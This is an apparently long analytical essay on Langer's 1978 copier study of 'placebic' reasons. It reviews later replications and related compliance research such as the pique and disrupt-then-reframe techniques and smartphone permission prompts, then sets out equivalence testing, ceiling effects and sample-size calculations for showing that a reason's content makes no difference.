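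People might also have agreed because the odd clause amused them. They would then have noticed that it was strange, which is close to the opposite of mindlessness. Oddity doesn't explain why the real reason worked equally well for small favours, because being in a rush isn't odd. The near-identical rates of 93% and 94% would then have two separate causes. Separate causes could still produce such similar rates, because both are close to the maximum and had little room to differ.

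The table gives each explanation's predictions and a test that could help to separate it from the others.

| Explanation | Small favour | Big favour | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script without thought | Placebic equals real, and both beat no reason | Placebic equals no reason, and real beats both | Vary only the content of the reason for a small favour, which should change nothing |
| Inference about need or politeness | Placebic beats no reason, and real does as well or better | Placebic helps a little or not at all, and real does better | Have people rate the speaker's need and politeness |
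| Sensible shortcut | Same as the script | Same as the script | Warn people about bad excuses, which should make them listen |
| Length | Both reasons beat no reason by about the same amount | Same, though perhaps by less | Add words that give no reason |
| Oddity | Placebic beats no reason, and real needs another explanation | Placebic beats no reason unless the cost outweighs the amusement | Use an empty reason that sounds ordinary |

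All five explanations can fit the small-favour results, if we allow a second cause for the effect of the real reason. The first three also fit the big-favour results well, and the samples are too small to rule out the other two. Several may be true, since different people at the copier could have agreed for different reasons.

### Folkes's four studies

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran one of these tests by varying the content of the reasons. In three of her studies, experimenters approached people at copying machines and asked to go first, as in the 1978 study. She distinguished controllable reasons, which describe something the speaker could help, such as not wanting to wait, from uncontrollable ones, such as feeling ill.

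The 82 people in Study 1 complied less often with a request that ended "because I don't want to wait" than with one that ended "because I feel really sick". Both requests ask a favour and then give a reason beginning with "because", so listeners who responded only to that pattern would have complied equally often with both.

Langer and colleagues hypothesised in 1978 that a message triggers thought when it is "structurally (rather than semantically) novel" or when it calls for effort. "Because I feel really sick" has the same structure as "because I'm in a rush", so they can't use this hypothesis to argue that a stranger who announces that she is sick startles people into paying attention. The result fits the hypothesis if the favours were big, since those take effort, but counts against it if they were small.

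Study 1 compared two reasons with each other, so it cannot show whether an empty reason beats no reason. One of them, "because I don't want to wait", is also hard to classify. People who ask to go first obviously don't want to wait, so the clause gives the listener almost as little information as "because I have to make copies". But it may suggest that the speaker has no better excuse and doesn't mind sounding selfish. Study 1 found a content effect if the clause counts as placebic. Even if it counts as a weak real reason, the study shows that people noticed which reason they heard.

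Studies 2 and 3, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with requests from the 1978 experiment. The controllable reasons got less compliance in both, and neither study replicated the 1978 results. This contradicts the idea that one reason works as well as another. Folkes's summary gives the direction of the differences but not the compliance rates, and it doesn't separate the presence effect from the content effect. If the bare request was among those that got more compliance than "I don't want to wait", then adding a reason lowered compliance, which "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply" cannot explain.

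A failure to replicate means less when a study is small. A rough calculation, assuming that Folkes divided her subjects evenly among three wordings and asked everyone for a small favour, puts 14 people in each group in Study 2. That would give about a 60% chance of a significant result if the true rates were the 60% and 93% found in 1978. If the true difference was half as large, which is plausible given how small the 1978 groups were, the chance falls to about 16%. For Study 3, with 32 people per wording, the chances are about 92% and 30%. Study 3 would probably have detected an effect as big as the original one, but either study could easily have missed a modest presence effect.

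In Study 4, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests. She concluded from the pattern of their compliance that they had processed the requests in depth. This pattern provides a benchmark for thoughtful people, so people at a copier who show it may have been thinking too. But different mental processes can produce the same answers. The listener in the invented example reproduces the 1978 results while paying full attention. A study that tells people to think also cannot show that they do so unprompted.

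Folkes's strongest evidence therefore concerns the content effect. People responded differently to different reasons, so at least some of them took in the content of the reasons. But those people might still have been more willing to help after an empty reason than after none.

### "Sometimes mindful and sometimes not"

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz replied in the same journal in 1985. They wrote that nothing in Folkes's results would change their position that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not". They saw the larger task as understanding how mindlessness works and specifying better when it occurs.

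This is a fair description of their earlier view, since they had predicted that content would matter for big favours. A few cases of people thinking do not refute the claim that people often act without thinking. Folkes's conclusion would go too far if it meant that people always attend to the reasons they hear.

The reply is much less useful as a theory. If people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, any result at a copier can be explained afterwards by saying that people were mindful if the content of the reason mattered and mindless if it didn't. To test the theory, a researcher has to know beforehand which people should be mindless. The 1978 paper offered a way to tell: a familiar structure and an easy response should together produce mindlessness. On that version, a clear difference in compliance between two ordinary-sounding reasons for a small favour would be evidence against the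 theory.

Langer and colleagues could instead have said that surprising content also makes people start thinking. But a person can notice that a reason is surprising only by taking in what it says, so they would then have had to specify how much of the content a mindless person processes. They might have proposed that people quickly check for anything unusual and pay closer attention only if they find it. Such a listener would pass over "I have to make copies" and stop at "I feel really sick". This is a more believable account of how people listen, but it is hard to distinguish from the sensible shortcut.

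This flexibility was already apparent in 1978, when Langer and colleagues explained the unexpected replies to their letters by proposing that people from the telephone directory had their own script. A theory that allows each group its own script can explain almost any set of return rates unless researchers establish the scripts first. Langer and colleagues did so for the memos but not for requests at the copier, so it remains an assumption that people there are used to being asked for favours with a reason rather than without one.

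Langer and colleagues also argued that laboratory subjects are self-conscious, which makes them think more than they usually would. That is a reasonable objection to Study 4, in which the students were told to think. It doesn't apply to the three studies at copying machines, where Folkes used much the same setting as the original.

The copier experiment tested one kind of request at one library, so it can't support or refute the paper's broadest suggestion, that mindlessness may be "the most common mode of social interaction". Later researchers pursued the general idea with other evidence. *The unbearable automaticity of being*, a review that cites Langer, argues that people's capacity for conscious, intentional control is quite limited, so most of moment-to-moment mental life must proceed without it. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether people at the copier took in what they heard,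 because attending to a short sentence takes little conscious control and a person can understand one without trying to.

"Automatic" also covers several features that need not occur together. The psychologist John Bargh suggested in 1994 that automatic behaviour usually has four: people are unaware of the process, don't start it intentionally, spend little effort on it and can't easily stop it. Someone using the sensible shortcut spends little effort but may be aware of doing so. The experimenters in 1978 recorded whether people said yes, which doesn't directly measure any of the four features.

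### The search for a direct replication

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the copier experiment, meaning one that compares all three original wordings for both small and big favours. Searches of the web, PubMed and a preprint server up to October 2026 found neither a direct replication nor a preregistered version, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. The searches could have missed an old or obscure replication.

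Psychologists remained interested in the effect, although its best-known demonstration still rested on the original sample. Shinobu Kitayama and Eugene Burnstein re-examined the mindlessness hypothesis in 1988. In 2007, Anthony Pratkanis included placebic reasons in an index of social influence tactics but called for more research on them, according to *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*. That paper calls the increase in compliance that comes from giving a reason the "because-heuristic".

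FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts also has no entry for the copier study on its page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the study. The page does include another of Langer's findings, from a 1975 study with Jane Roth on the illusion of control, with one successful replication and one mixed result. The copier study's absence is only weak evidence that nobody has repeated it, because the atlas also omits Folkes's partial replication.

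The atlas lists seven findings from the journal's 1970s volumes, with nine attempts to replicate them. Four attempts succeeded, four failed and one had a mixed result. Seven findings are too few for a reliable success rate, and researchers may choose to retest findings they already doubt. Still, these results give little reason to assume that an untested finding from that decade would replicate.

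One of the successes was also an experiment on compliance. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that students were more likely to agree to a two-hour trip to the zoo if they had first turned down a much larger request. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes how a team repeated the experiment 45 years later on another continent. So old compliance experiments can still be repeated, though a repeat of the copier study might need to replace the copier with something people still use, such as a shared printer or a ticket machine.

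A replication would need many more people than the original. If the true presence effect for small favours is half the 1978 estimate, raising compliance from 60% to 76.5%, researchers would need about 120 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting it. Three wordings would take about 360 people, all asked for small favours. Only 46 of the 120 requests in 1978 were for small favours, and at that rate researchers would have to approach about 950 people. They could avoid most of the extra approaches by having the requester always ask to copy a single page, which would make nearly every favour small.

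## When the content of a reason changes compliance

Nobody seems to have repeated the copier experiment exactly, but researchers have used its empty reasons, or its logic, to study other requests. Their work suggests four boundary conditions (circumstances that determine whether an effect appears): how burdensome the request is, the quality of the reason, the listener's attention and differences between people. Few of these experiments included a truly placebic reason. Many compared a weak reason with a better one, so they can't measure a presence effect.

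### The cost of agreeing

The size of a request is what the listener gives up by agreeing, such as time, money or privacy. The 1978 experiment measured it in pages, while Carrie Pollock, Shane Smith, Eric Knowles and Heather Bruce measured it in dollars in 1998.

In a study of a sales trick called "that's not all", students sold chocolates on the University of Arkansas campus, at $1 for a small box and $5 for a large one. The trick is to name a price and then improve the offer before the customer answers. Some customers heard only the actual price, and others heard a higher price that then dropped. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, reports that 76% bought the small box after the price drop, compared with 45% of those who heard only the $1 price. The trick made no significant difference for the large box.

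Pollock and colleagues suspected that people buying a $1 box of candy weren't thinking much, so they used the copier test to check. According to the University of Arkansas' *Out of Mind, Out of Pocket*, the real reason for buying was "These candies are fudge, hand-dipped in chocolate, with pecans." The empty one was "These candies are made of chocolate and sold in this box." In Dolinski's account, the empty reason raised sales of the $1 box as much as the real one did, but only the real reason raised sales of the $5 box. Small and big favours showed the same pattern in 1978.

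This is the closest thing to a second test of the original finding, and it involves a different decision: buying chocolates rather than stepping aside for a stranger. The empty sentence about the box also doesn't contain the word "because", so if it worked, the presence effect doesn't depend on that word.

Neither account gives the number of customers or the sales rates for the three pitches, so readers cannot tell how large the effects were or how precisely the experiment measured them. The accounts also differ on the design. The University of Arkansas describes customers choosing between the two boxes, whereas Dolinski describes the boxes as separate experimental conditions. If customers chose, those who wanted a $5 box may have differed from those who wanted a $1 box in ways other than the price they faced. For example, someone buying a present may listen more closely to what is in the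 box.

The university and Dolinski also disagree about the large box's starting price, which the university gives as $6.50 and Dolinski as $5.25. The small box dropped from $1.25 to $1, a cut of 20%. The large box dropped to $5, which is a cut of 23% from $6.50 but less than 5% from $5.25. If Dolinski's figure is right, customers may have ignored the trick because the saving was trivial, not because they were thinking harder. This problem affects only the evidence about the price drop, not the comparison between the reasons.

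Dolinski doubts that people stop falling for the trick whenever a purchase is expensive. He thinks it works on wavering customers because a new argument is enough to persuade them. Almost any argument will do for a cheap item, but an expensive one needs a stronger argument. He has watched a man at Wrocław's main railway station sell sets of knives for $50 by promising a surprise gift worth $100, which turns out to be two more sets of the same knives. This is an anecdote, but the results of a computer simulation by Yun-Oh Whang (2012) are consistent with his view. Students said what they would pay for a television and then saw an offer. When the final price was still above the figure they had named, a delayed price cut raised their inclination to buy from 3.92 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. When the final price was below that figure, the delay made almost no difference (4.77 and 4.82). The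 students weren't spending real money, so they may have been less careful than real shoppers.

Dolinski's explanation works better for discounts than for empty reasons. Saving 25 cents is a small argument for buying a box of chocolates, but the fact that they are made of chocolate is not an argument for buying them. Mentioning it can change a customer's decision only if the customer accepts it as an argument without examining it, or infers something from the fact that the seller said it.

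### The quality of the reason

The quality of a reason is how strongly it would support agreeing if it were true. Folkes showed in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* that quality can matter even at a copying machine, where people complied more often when told "I feel really sick" than when told "I don't want to wait". Other researchers have studied when listeners notice a reason's quality and how they respond when they notice it is poor.

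In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo varied both the number and the strength of the arguments in a message (described in Luttrell, Briñol and Petty, 2014, *Mindful Versus Mindless Thinking and Persuasion*). Adding arguments could make the message more persuasive to people who were thinking little, whether the arguments were strong or weak. For people who were thinking hard, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive and adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

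The last result suggests that an empty reason could do worse than none, if thoughtful listeners count poor arguments against the speaker. The theory behind the copier experiment predicts instead that a thoughtful listener will treat an empty reason as if it were absent. Petty and Cacioppo measured persuasion rather than compliance, and their weak arguments did have some content, so the idea that empty reasons reduce compliance remains a prediction.

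*A Test of the Automaticity Assumption of Compliance Tactics* (Conner, Miller and Brannon, 2014) summarises a restaurant field experiment that found something similar with real purchases. In 2001, Brannon and Brock offered customers a product that was available either "today only" or all year, and gave them either a strong or a weak argument for buying it. Customers with only today to decide distinguished more sharply between the strong and weak arguments than customers who had all year, and the weak argument backfired. One might expect a deadline to make customers give less attention to the argument, since sellers use short deadlines to hurry people into a decision.

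Conner and colleagues point out that the other half of the result is ambiguous. Customers who heard the deadline and the strong argument bought most often, but they may have bought because the argument convinced them or because they felt pressed by the deadline. A neutral argument would have helped to separate these explanations. If customers had bought just as often after hearing it with the deadline, that would have suggested the deadline was the cause.

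### The listener's attention

Attention here means how much of a request the listener takes in and weighs. Experimenters can't observe it directly at a copier or on a street, so they try to change it and see whether compliance changes too.

The best-known attempt to interrupt an automatic response is the pique technique. Passers-by usually refuse automatically when someone asks them for money. Asking for 47 cents instead of 50 is supposed to interrupt the refusal and make them consider the request. Langer and colleagues proposed the opposite script for small favours, in which people automatically say yes. As Dolinski notes, an odd request should backfire when people normally agree without thinking.

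Michael Santos, Craig Leve and Anthony Pratkanis introduced the pique technique in 1994. A woman of about 21 posed as a panhandler and asked people on a wharf for 17 cents, 37 cents, a quarter or any change. Asking for 17 or 37 cents raised compliance from 23% to 37%. These unusual requests also made people curious, and 11% asked a question about them, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary ones. But when the researchers had people imagine the scene and write down their thoughts, both types of request produced the same kinds of thoughts, except that people who imagined an unusual request more often said they would ask what the money was for.

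In 2007, Jerry Burger and colleagues used the logic of the copier experiment to test whether asking for an odd amount of money makes people think. They had a young woman ask people for "any change" or for 37 cents. If someone asked why she needed 37 cents, she gave either a specific answer, "Because I need to buy a stamp", or a vague one, "Because I need to buy some things". The vague answer is close to placebic, since most people use money to buy things. People who had started to think should have been more willing to give after hearing about the stamp.

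| Request | Gave money | People approached | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 18.8% | 117 | $0.07 |
| 37 cents, listener did not ask why | 25.9% | 143 | $0.10 |
| 37 cents, listener asked and got the specific answer | 87.1% | 31 | $0.38 |
| 37 cents, listener asked and got the vague answer | 70.0% | 30 | $0.37 |

Dolinski concludes that the content of the answer was irrelevant. The average gifts support him, but the compliance rates don't. Of the people who heard about the stamp, 27 of 31 gave, compared with 21 of 30 who heard the vague answer, a difference of 17 percentage points in the direction that Burger and colleagues would expect from thoughtful listeners. A rough 95% interval runs from −3 to 37 points, which includes both no effect and a large one, so the experiment can't establish whether content mattered. The average gifts match only because fewer people gave after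 the vague answer but they gave more each, about 53 cents compared with 44, a difference that a few generous people could account for.

The experiment also does not measure a presence effect. The people who asked had already stopped and taken an interest, so comparing the 70% who gave after an empty answer with the 26% who gave without asking does not isolate the effect of the answer. To measure that effect, the panhandler would have had to leave some questions unanswered.

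The questions themselves seem to have mattered. Of the 204 people asked for 37 cents, 37 (18%) gave without asking why, about the same share as the 19% who gave when asked for any change. The 48 people who asked why and then gave account for the whole increase. Burger and colleagues suggested that a conversation makes a stranger seem more like an acquaintance, whom people help with small favours. They also considered that people might have asked because they had already decided to give. That would explain why those who asked gave more often than those who didn't, but it can't by itself explain why more people gave in total when the amount was odd. In a second experiment, compliance rose from 17% for requests of 25 or 50 cents to 42% for 37 cents, and Dolinski again reports that the content of the answer made no difference.

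The pique technique fails when the odd amount doesn't start a conversation. Feeley, Dietrich and Musone (2014), in *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining*, asked people to donate either $3.00 or $3.17 to charity. In their first study, with 54 people, 21% gave when asked for $3.00 and 15% when asked for $3.17. In the second, the rates were 25% and 21%, and a third study outside an arts centre found no significant advantage for the odd amount either. The odd amount didn't make people significantly more likely to reply. Across both amounts in the first study, 54% of the people who replied with a question or comment donated, compared with 7% of everyone else.

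These studies had only 26 to 42 people in each odd-amount group, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Feeley and colleagues also suggest that $3 may have been too much to ask. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's meta-analysis of six studies, described by Fradera (2017) in *The pique persuasion technique plays on our curiosity and it’s surprisingly effective*, gives some support to that idea, because the technique worked better for requests under a dollar. Odd amounts increased the chance of a donation, with an effect size of .27, but not the size of the gifts. If .27 is a correlation, the measure Feeley uses elsewhere, it is about as large as the effect in Burger's second experiment. The technique also worked better in France than in the United States. It worked better when the person asking immediately explained what the money was for, although that comparison doesn't show whether an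 empty explanation would have worked as well.

An interruption can also make people less careful. In the "disrupt-then-reframe" technique, the seller says something confusing and follows it immediately with a reason to agree. Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles (1999) had people sell note cards door to door for charity. They quoted the price either as "three dollars" or as "300 pennies", which they translated into dollars a moment later, and sometimes added "It's a bargain." Dolinski gives the results of their second study:

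| | Without "It's a bargain" | With "It's a bargain" |
|---|---|---|
| Price in dollars | 25% bought | 30% bought |
| Price in pennies, then dollars | 35% bought | 70% bought |

"It's a bargain" is a weak reason, because the customer has only the seller's word for it. It raised sales by 5 points after an ordinary price and by 35 points after a confusing one. In the next study, only 25% of customers bought when the seller said it before giving the price in pennies. Christopher Carpenter and Franklin Boster proposed in 2009 that confused people take in an argument without noticing its flaws. Dolinski reports that in their own experiments, the quality of the argument did not affect whether the technique of confusing people and then giving a reason worked. Carpenter and Boster's meta-analysis of 14 studies confirmed that the technique increases compliance, especially when the request isn't a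 sale.

Researchers expected an odd amount to make people think more and a price in pennies to make them think less, though both are surprising. Surprise alone doesn't predict whether the content of a reason will matter. To find out, an experimenter also has to vary the quality of the reason and see whether people respond to the difference.

Conner and colleagues did this with two standard influence tactics. They asked students who drank at least occasionally to avoid drinking to excess for one week. Some students first received a small request, to skip alcohol on one night of their choice. This foot-in-the-door tactic relies on people wanting to be consistent after agreeing to something small. Others first received an extreme request, to give up alcohol for a month and let the campus newspaper publish their names. This door-in-the-face tactic relies on people feeling that they owe the other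 person a concession after refusing a request. A control group received no preliminary request.

All the students then read a 267-word message about drinking. A neutral version listed harmful consequences, while a weak version offered opinions, such as the claim that their parents' generation had plenty of fun without getting drunk. In a pretest, people rated the persuasiveness of the neutral version at an average of 3.88 on a seven-point scale and the weak version at 2.85. Finally, the students rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to avoid drinking to excess that week.

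Among students who read the weak message, those who had received either preliminary request gave lower ratings than those who had received none. If the tactics worked by making people agree automatically, they shouldn't have lowered these ratings. Conner and colleagues concluded that such tactics sometimes make people think more carefully about what follows.

The final sample was 129 of the 160 students who took part. Following common practice in this field, Conner and colleagues dropped 15 students who agreed to the extreme request and 4 who refused the small one. Another 12 gave incomplete answers. Dropping 15 unusually willing students would lower the door-in-the-face group's average even if the tactic did nothing. But dropping a few unwilling students should raise the foot-in-the-door group's average, so the exclusions can't explain why that group's ratings fell too. Each of the six combinations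 of tactic and message had only about 21 students, and their ratings measured what they expected to do, not what they drank.

### Differences between people

Some people may be more easily satisfied by a poor reason than others. Much of the evidence Dolinski gives for this comes from research on the disrupt-then-reframe technique and concerns the need for cognitive closure, a person's desire for a firm answer and dislike of ambiguity.

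In 2007, Frank Kardes and colleagues invited students on a campus to join an interest group for a half-yearly fee of €3. They told some students the fee in euros and others "300 euro cents" followed by the amount in euros, and they told everyone that it was a really small investment. Of the students who heard the ordinary price, 13% joined, compared with 30% of those who heard the confusing one. All the students then completed a questionnaire measuring their need for closure. Among those who had heard the confusing price, 43% of the students who scored above the median had joined, compared with 17% of those who scored below it.

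Students with a high need for closure might have been keener to join whatever they heard, and Dolinski doesn't give separate rates for high and low scorers among the students who heard the ordinary price. But only 13% of those students joined overall. If half of them had a high need for closure, and everyone who joined came from that half, the rate among high scorers would still have been only 26%. The confusing price therefore seems to have affected high scorers beyond any general keenness, though a small sample could make the comparison less reliable. The students filled in the questionnaire after deciding, so the request could also have influenced their answers. A further experiment by the same researchers supported the role of need for closure.

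Calling the fee a small investment was a weak reason but not an empty one. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might also accept "because I have to make copies", since it offers an answer of sorts, but the experiment with the interest group doesn't test that.

Whether a reason gives someone new information also depends on what they already know. Smartphone permission requests illustrate this well because millions of people with very different knowledge receive the same words.

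### Permission requests on smartphones

When an app needs access to a phone's camera or location, the phone asks the user to grant or deny permission, and the developer may add a sentence explaining why the app needs it. Security researchers Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied the influence of these sentences in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*.

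Cao (2020) followed real decisions on a much larger scale than any of the street and campus experiments. He recruited 1,780 people in 10 countries through mobile advertising and had them install an Android app that monitored their behaviour for 30 days. The app also surveyed them during their ordinary phone use, so they didn't have to remember a decision weeks later.

When researchers monitored Android users on their own phones, the users denied requests that came with an explanation about half as often as requests without one. They were also more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected as one they had expected. Both differences remained when the researchers controlled for other factors.

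These are large differences in decisions that people made for their own reasons. But the developers, not the researchers, decided which requests came with an explanation. Developers who explain their requests may also make better-known apps or ask at more sensible moments, and statistical controls can adjust only for differences the researchers measured. Even if the explanations did cause the drop in denials, the comparison can't separate the presence effect from the content effect.

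The wording of an explanation seems to matter. Researchers extracted explanations from Android apps, tested their components in a user study, and concluded that developers should prioritize specific phrasings to improve users' decisions. This is evidence that users take in at least some of the content. To find out whether an empty explanation works better than none, researchers would have to show some users an empty one, such as "This app needs camera permission in order to use your camera".

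The finding about expectations suggests how to refine that test. A user who opens a map and sees a request for his location can already guess the reason, so an explanation will often be placebic for him. If a torch app asks for his location, a similar explanation can tell him something new. If explanations reduced denials only for unexpected requests, that would suggest that their content matters. If they reduced denials equally for expected requests, that would suggest that even an explanation the user could have guessed has some effect.

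Permission requests also show that complying can take little effort but have lasting consequences. Tapping "allow" may give an app lasting access to the user's location or photographs, though it takes no more effort than tapping "deny". An account based on effort therefore predicts little scrutiny, but the user has to think about the request to notice what he is giving up. At the copier, the stranger made the size of the favor clear by saying how many pages she had.

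### How much support each condition has

The effect of reason quality has the best support from repeated studies. Different teams have found that people distinguish between better and worse reasons at copying machines, in a restaurant and in persuasive messages. There is less evidence that a poor reason can do worse than no reason, and that evidence concerns weak arguments rather than empty ones.

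Two teams have tested whether the size of a request changes how people respond to empty reasons, one at the copier in 1978 and the other with the chocolates in 1998. Both reported that the content of a reason mattered more for larger requests. The 1978 samples were too small to establish this, and the published summaries of the 1998 experiment omit the numbers needed to judge it. The effect is plausible, but no large study has tested it.

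In research on attention, repeated experiments show that odd or confusing requests can increase compliance, although some attempts to replicate the pique technique have failed. Results conflict on whether such requests make people more responsive to content. The evidence that foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face requests can increase scrutiny comes from the one experiment with 129 students. The restaurant experiment found a similar effect, but with a deadline instead of a preliminary request. The evidence on need for closure comes from two experiments by one team, and the one with the interest group used a weak reason, so it didn't directly test placebic reasons.

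## What it takes to show that content makes no difference

Researchers and their readers have concluded more than once that the content of a reason made no difference: at the copier when the favour was small, with the $1 box of chocolates, and when a panhandler explained why she wanted 37 cents. A claim of no difference needs a kind of evidence that none of these experiments provides. (The intervals, sample sizes and other worked figures below are new calculations, except where the text credits a source.)

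### A non-significant difference

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two rates were the same. In a small study few results are surprising, so a non-significant difference may mean that the rates are close or that the study had too few people to detect a difference.

In the 1978 study, 14 of 15 people agreed to a small favour after the empty reason and 15 of 16 after the real one. Fisher's exact test gives this comparison a p-value of 1, the highest possible. But the groups are so small that each person counts for 6 or 7 percentage points. If one more person had refused after the real reason, compliance in that group would have been 88%, below the 93% for the empty reason.

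A confidence interval shows how little the data settle. It gives the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015), in *Approximate and Fiducial Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Two Binomial Proportions*, describe a method by Robert Newcombe that starts with a separate 95% interval for each rate. These run from 71.7% to 98.9% for the real reason and from 70.2% to 98.8% for the empty one. The method then combines the distances between each observed rate and the ends of its interval:

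Lower limit = .0042 − √(.2208² + .0548²) = −.223

Upper limit = .0042 + √(.0514² + .2315²) = +.241

The observed content effect is .0042, less than half a percentage point. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points in favour of the empty reason to 24 points in favour of the real one.

Langer and colleagues called the two compliance rates "virtually identical", which is true of the 31 people they approached. Their planned contrast pooled the two groups, so it did not test whether the two reasons worked equally well.

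Psychologists often treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimated that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly said the effect might exist but the study had missed it. They used a strict standard, counting even articles that merely called two groups "similar".

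### Testing for equality within a margin

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can show that a difference is probably too small to matter if they first specify how small that is. For back pain rated on a 100-millimetre line, the paper gives a margin of 9 millimetres, because that is the point where patients report feeling slightly better.

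An equivalence test checks whether the difference lies within such a margin. The usual procedure, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain for biologists, consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points at the copier, the two claims to test would be:

1. The real reason wins at least 10 points more compliance than the empty one.
2. The empty reason wins at least 10 points more compliance than the real one.

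If the data reject both claims at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the reasons differ in effectiveness by less than 10 points. Equivalently, the researcher can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

The 90% interval for the 1978 data runs from −17.8 to +19.5 points, so the experiment fails the equivalence test at both ends. It could not have passed, because the interval would have run from about −14 to +15 even if all 31 people had agreed.

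The 1978 data would pass with a margin of 20 points, but that margin is larger than the 18-point content effect for big favours, which Langer and colleagues took as a sign that the reason mattered. They could hardly have called a difference of that size negligible when the favour was small.

Researchers therefore have to justify the margin before seeing the data. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens a muscle, where acidity could explain the weakness only if the muscle's pH changed by about 0.3. They suggest a margin of 0.1, a third of that change. The 1978 presence effect for small favours was 33 points, and a third of that is 11, so by the same reasoning 10 points is a reasonable margin for the content effect.

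A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. If 75% of 10,000 people agreed after an empty reason and 77% of another 10,000 agreed after a real one, the difference would be highly significant, but its 90% confidence interval would run only from 1 to 3 percentage points. Anyone who had set 10 points as the smallest difference worth caring about would have to accept that the effect of content was negligible.

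Few psychologists used equivalence tests when Langer and colleagues ran the copier study, so it would be unfair to blame them for leaving one out. These tests have become more common in psychology since guides such as Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017), so people who cite the study today have less excuse for overlooking the omission.

### The ceiling problem

A larger sample would still have left a ceiling effect, with compliance too close to its maximum to rise much. When 93% of people agree after an empty reason, a real reason can add at most 7 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the researcher can therefore rule out a large advantage for the real reason before approaching anyone.

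A ceiling can also make it seem that content matters only for big favours. At the copier, the real reason raised compliance with big favours from 24% to 42%, which multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.3. The same increase in the odds would raise compliance with small favours from 93.3% to only 96.9%, a rise of less than 4 points compared with 18 for big favours. Detecting the smaller rise would take about 550 people per group, and the experimenters had 15 and 16.

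Psychologists have argued over ceilings in other experiments. In 2008, Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall replied that no difference could appear because so many people in both groups had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways and mostly disagreed with her. Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson (2019) recount this dispute in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* and use simulations to study the problem in general. In the simulations, ceilings biased the estimated differences between groups and the results of equivalence tests. They also hid interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. The 1978 theory predicts an interaction in which the size of the favour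 changes the effect of the reason.

Results near a ceiling also depend more on the choice of statistical method. Flandre (2011), in *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, reanalysed 11 drug trials. In one, 98.8% of patients in both groups responded, and the 95% interval for the difference was about ±3 points by the simplest method and about ±7 by another. For the copier data, with a margin of 15 points, the simplest method gives a 90% interval of −14.1 to +14.95, which barely passes, but Newcombe's method gives an interval that extends beyond the margin. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang found that in small samples the simplest method's intervals contain the true difference less often than they should, so Newcombe's result is safer.

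The remedy is to choose a request that many people refuse. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory research, recommends pilot studies to adjust a test's difficulty until few people get the highest or lowest possible score. The obvious adjustment at a copier is to ask to copy more pages, but that makes the favour bigger, and according to the 1978 theory, people start to think when a favour is big. A fair test of the theory needs a very small request that people still often refuse, such as a request to sign up for a free newsletter.

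### Sample sizes

Suppose a pilot study finds that 60% of people agree to the bare request, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. *Impact of vaginal microbiota on the clinical efficacy and long-term recurrence*, a paper on a drug trial, gives a formula that also allows for a margin. With the margin set to zero, the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

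n = 7.85 × (.60 × .40 + .75 × .25) / .15² = 149.1, or 150 people

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

To show that real and empty reasons work equally well to within a margin d, when both win compliance at a rate p, the formula becomes:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

n = 8.56 × (2 × .75 × .25) / .10² = 321.1, or 322 people

The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because both one-sided tests have to succeed. If the true difference is zero, a 20% risk of failure splits into 10% at each end. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* uses a formula that keeps 0.84, which gives 232 people per group without the adjustment for clusters. With that many people, the chance of passing both tests would be only about 60%.

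| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 60% to 75% | 150 |
| Show equality within 15 points, at 75% | 143 |
| Show equality within 10 points, at 75% | 322 |
| Show equality within 5 points, at 75% | 1,285 |

Showing equality is therefore no harder than showing a difference of the same size. It takes more people here because 10 points is a smaller difference than 15. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the two numbers should be the same, since both should be the smallest difference that matters.

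A study needs fewer participants when response rates are near 100%. With an expected response rate of 91%, the drug trial needed only 127 patients per group to check that one treatment was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the other. At a copier, part of that reduction would be illusory, because near-universal compliance would keep the two rates close even if the content of the reason mattered.

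### Other requirements

Carelessness usually makes a difference harder to find, so researchers looking for one have a reason to be careful. But it makes equality easier to find, as Flandre points out about drug trials. Suppose a real reason raises compliance by 16 percentage points more than an empty one, but the experimenter mumbles and half the listeners can't make out the reason they're given. The difference shrinks to 8 points, and the experiment may pass a test of equality with a 10-point margin. A large sample doesn't correct this problem, so the experiment has to be designed to prevent it.

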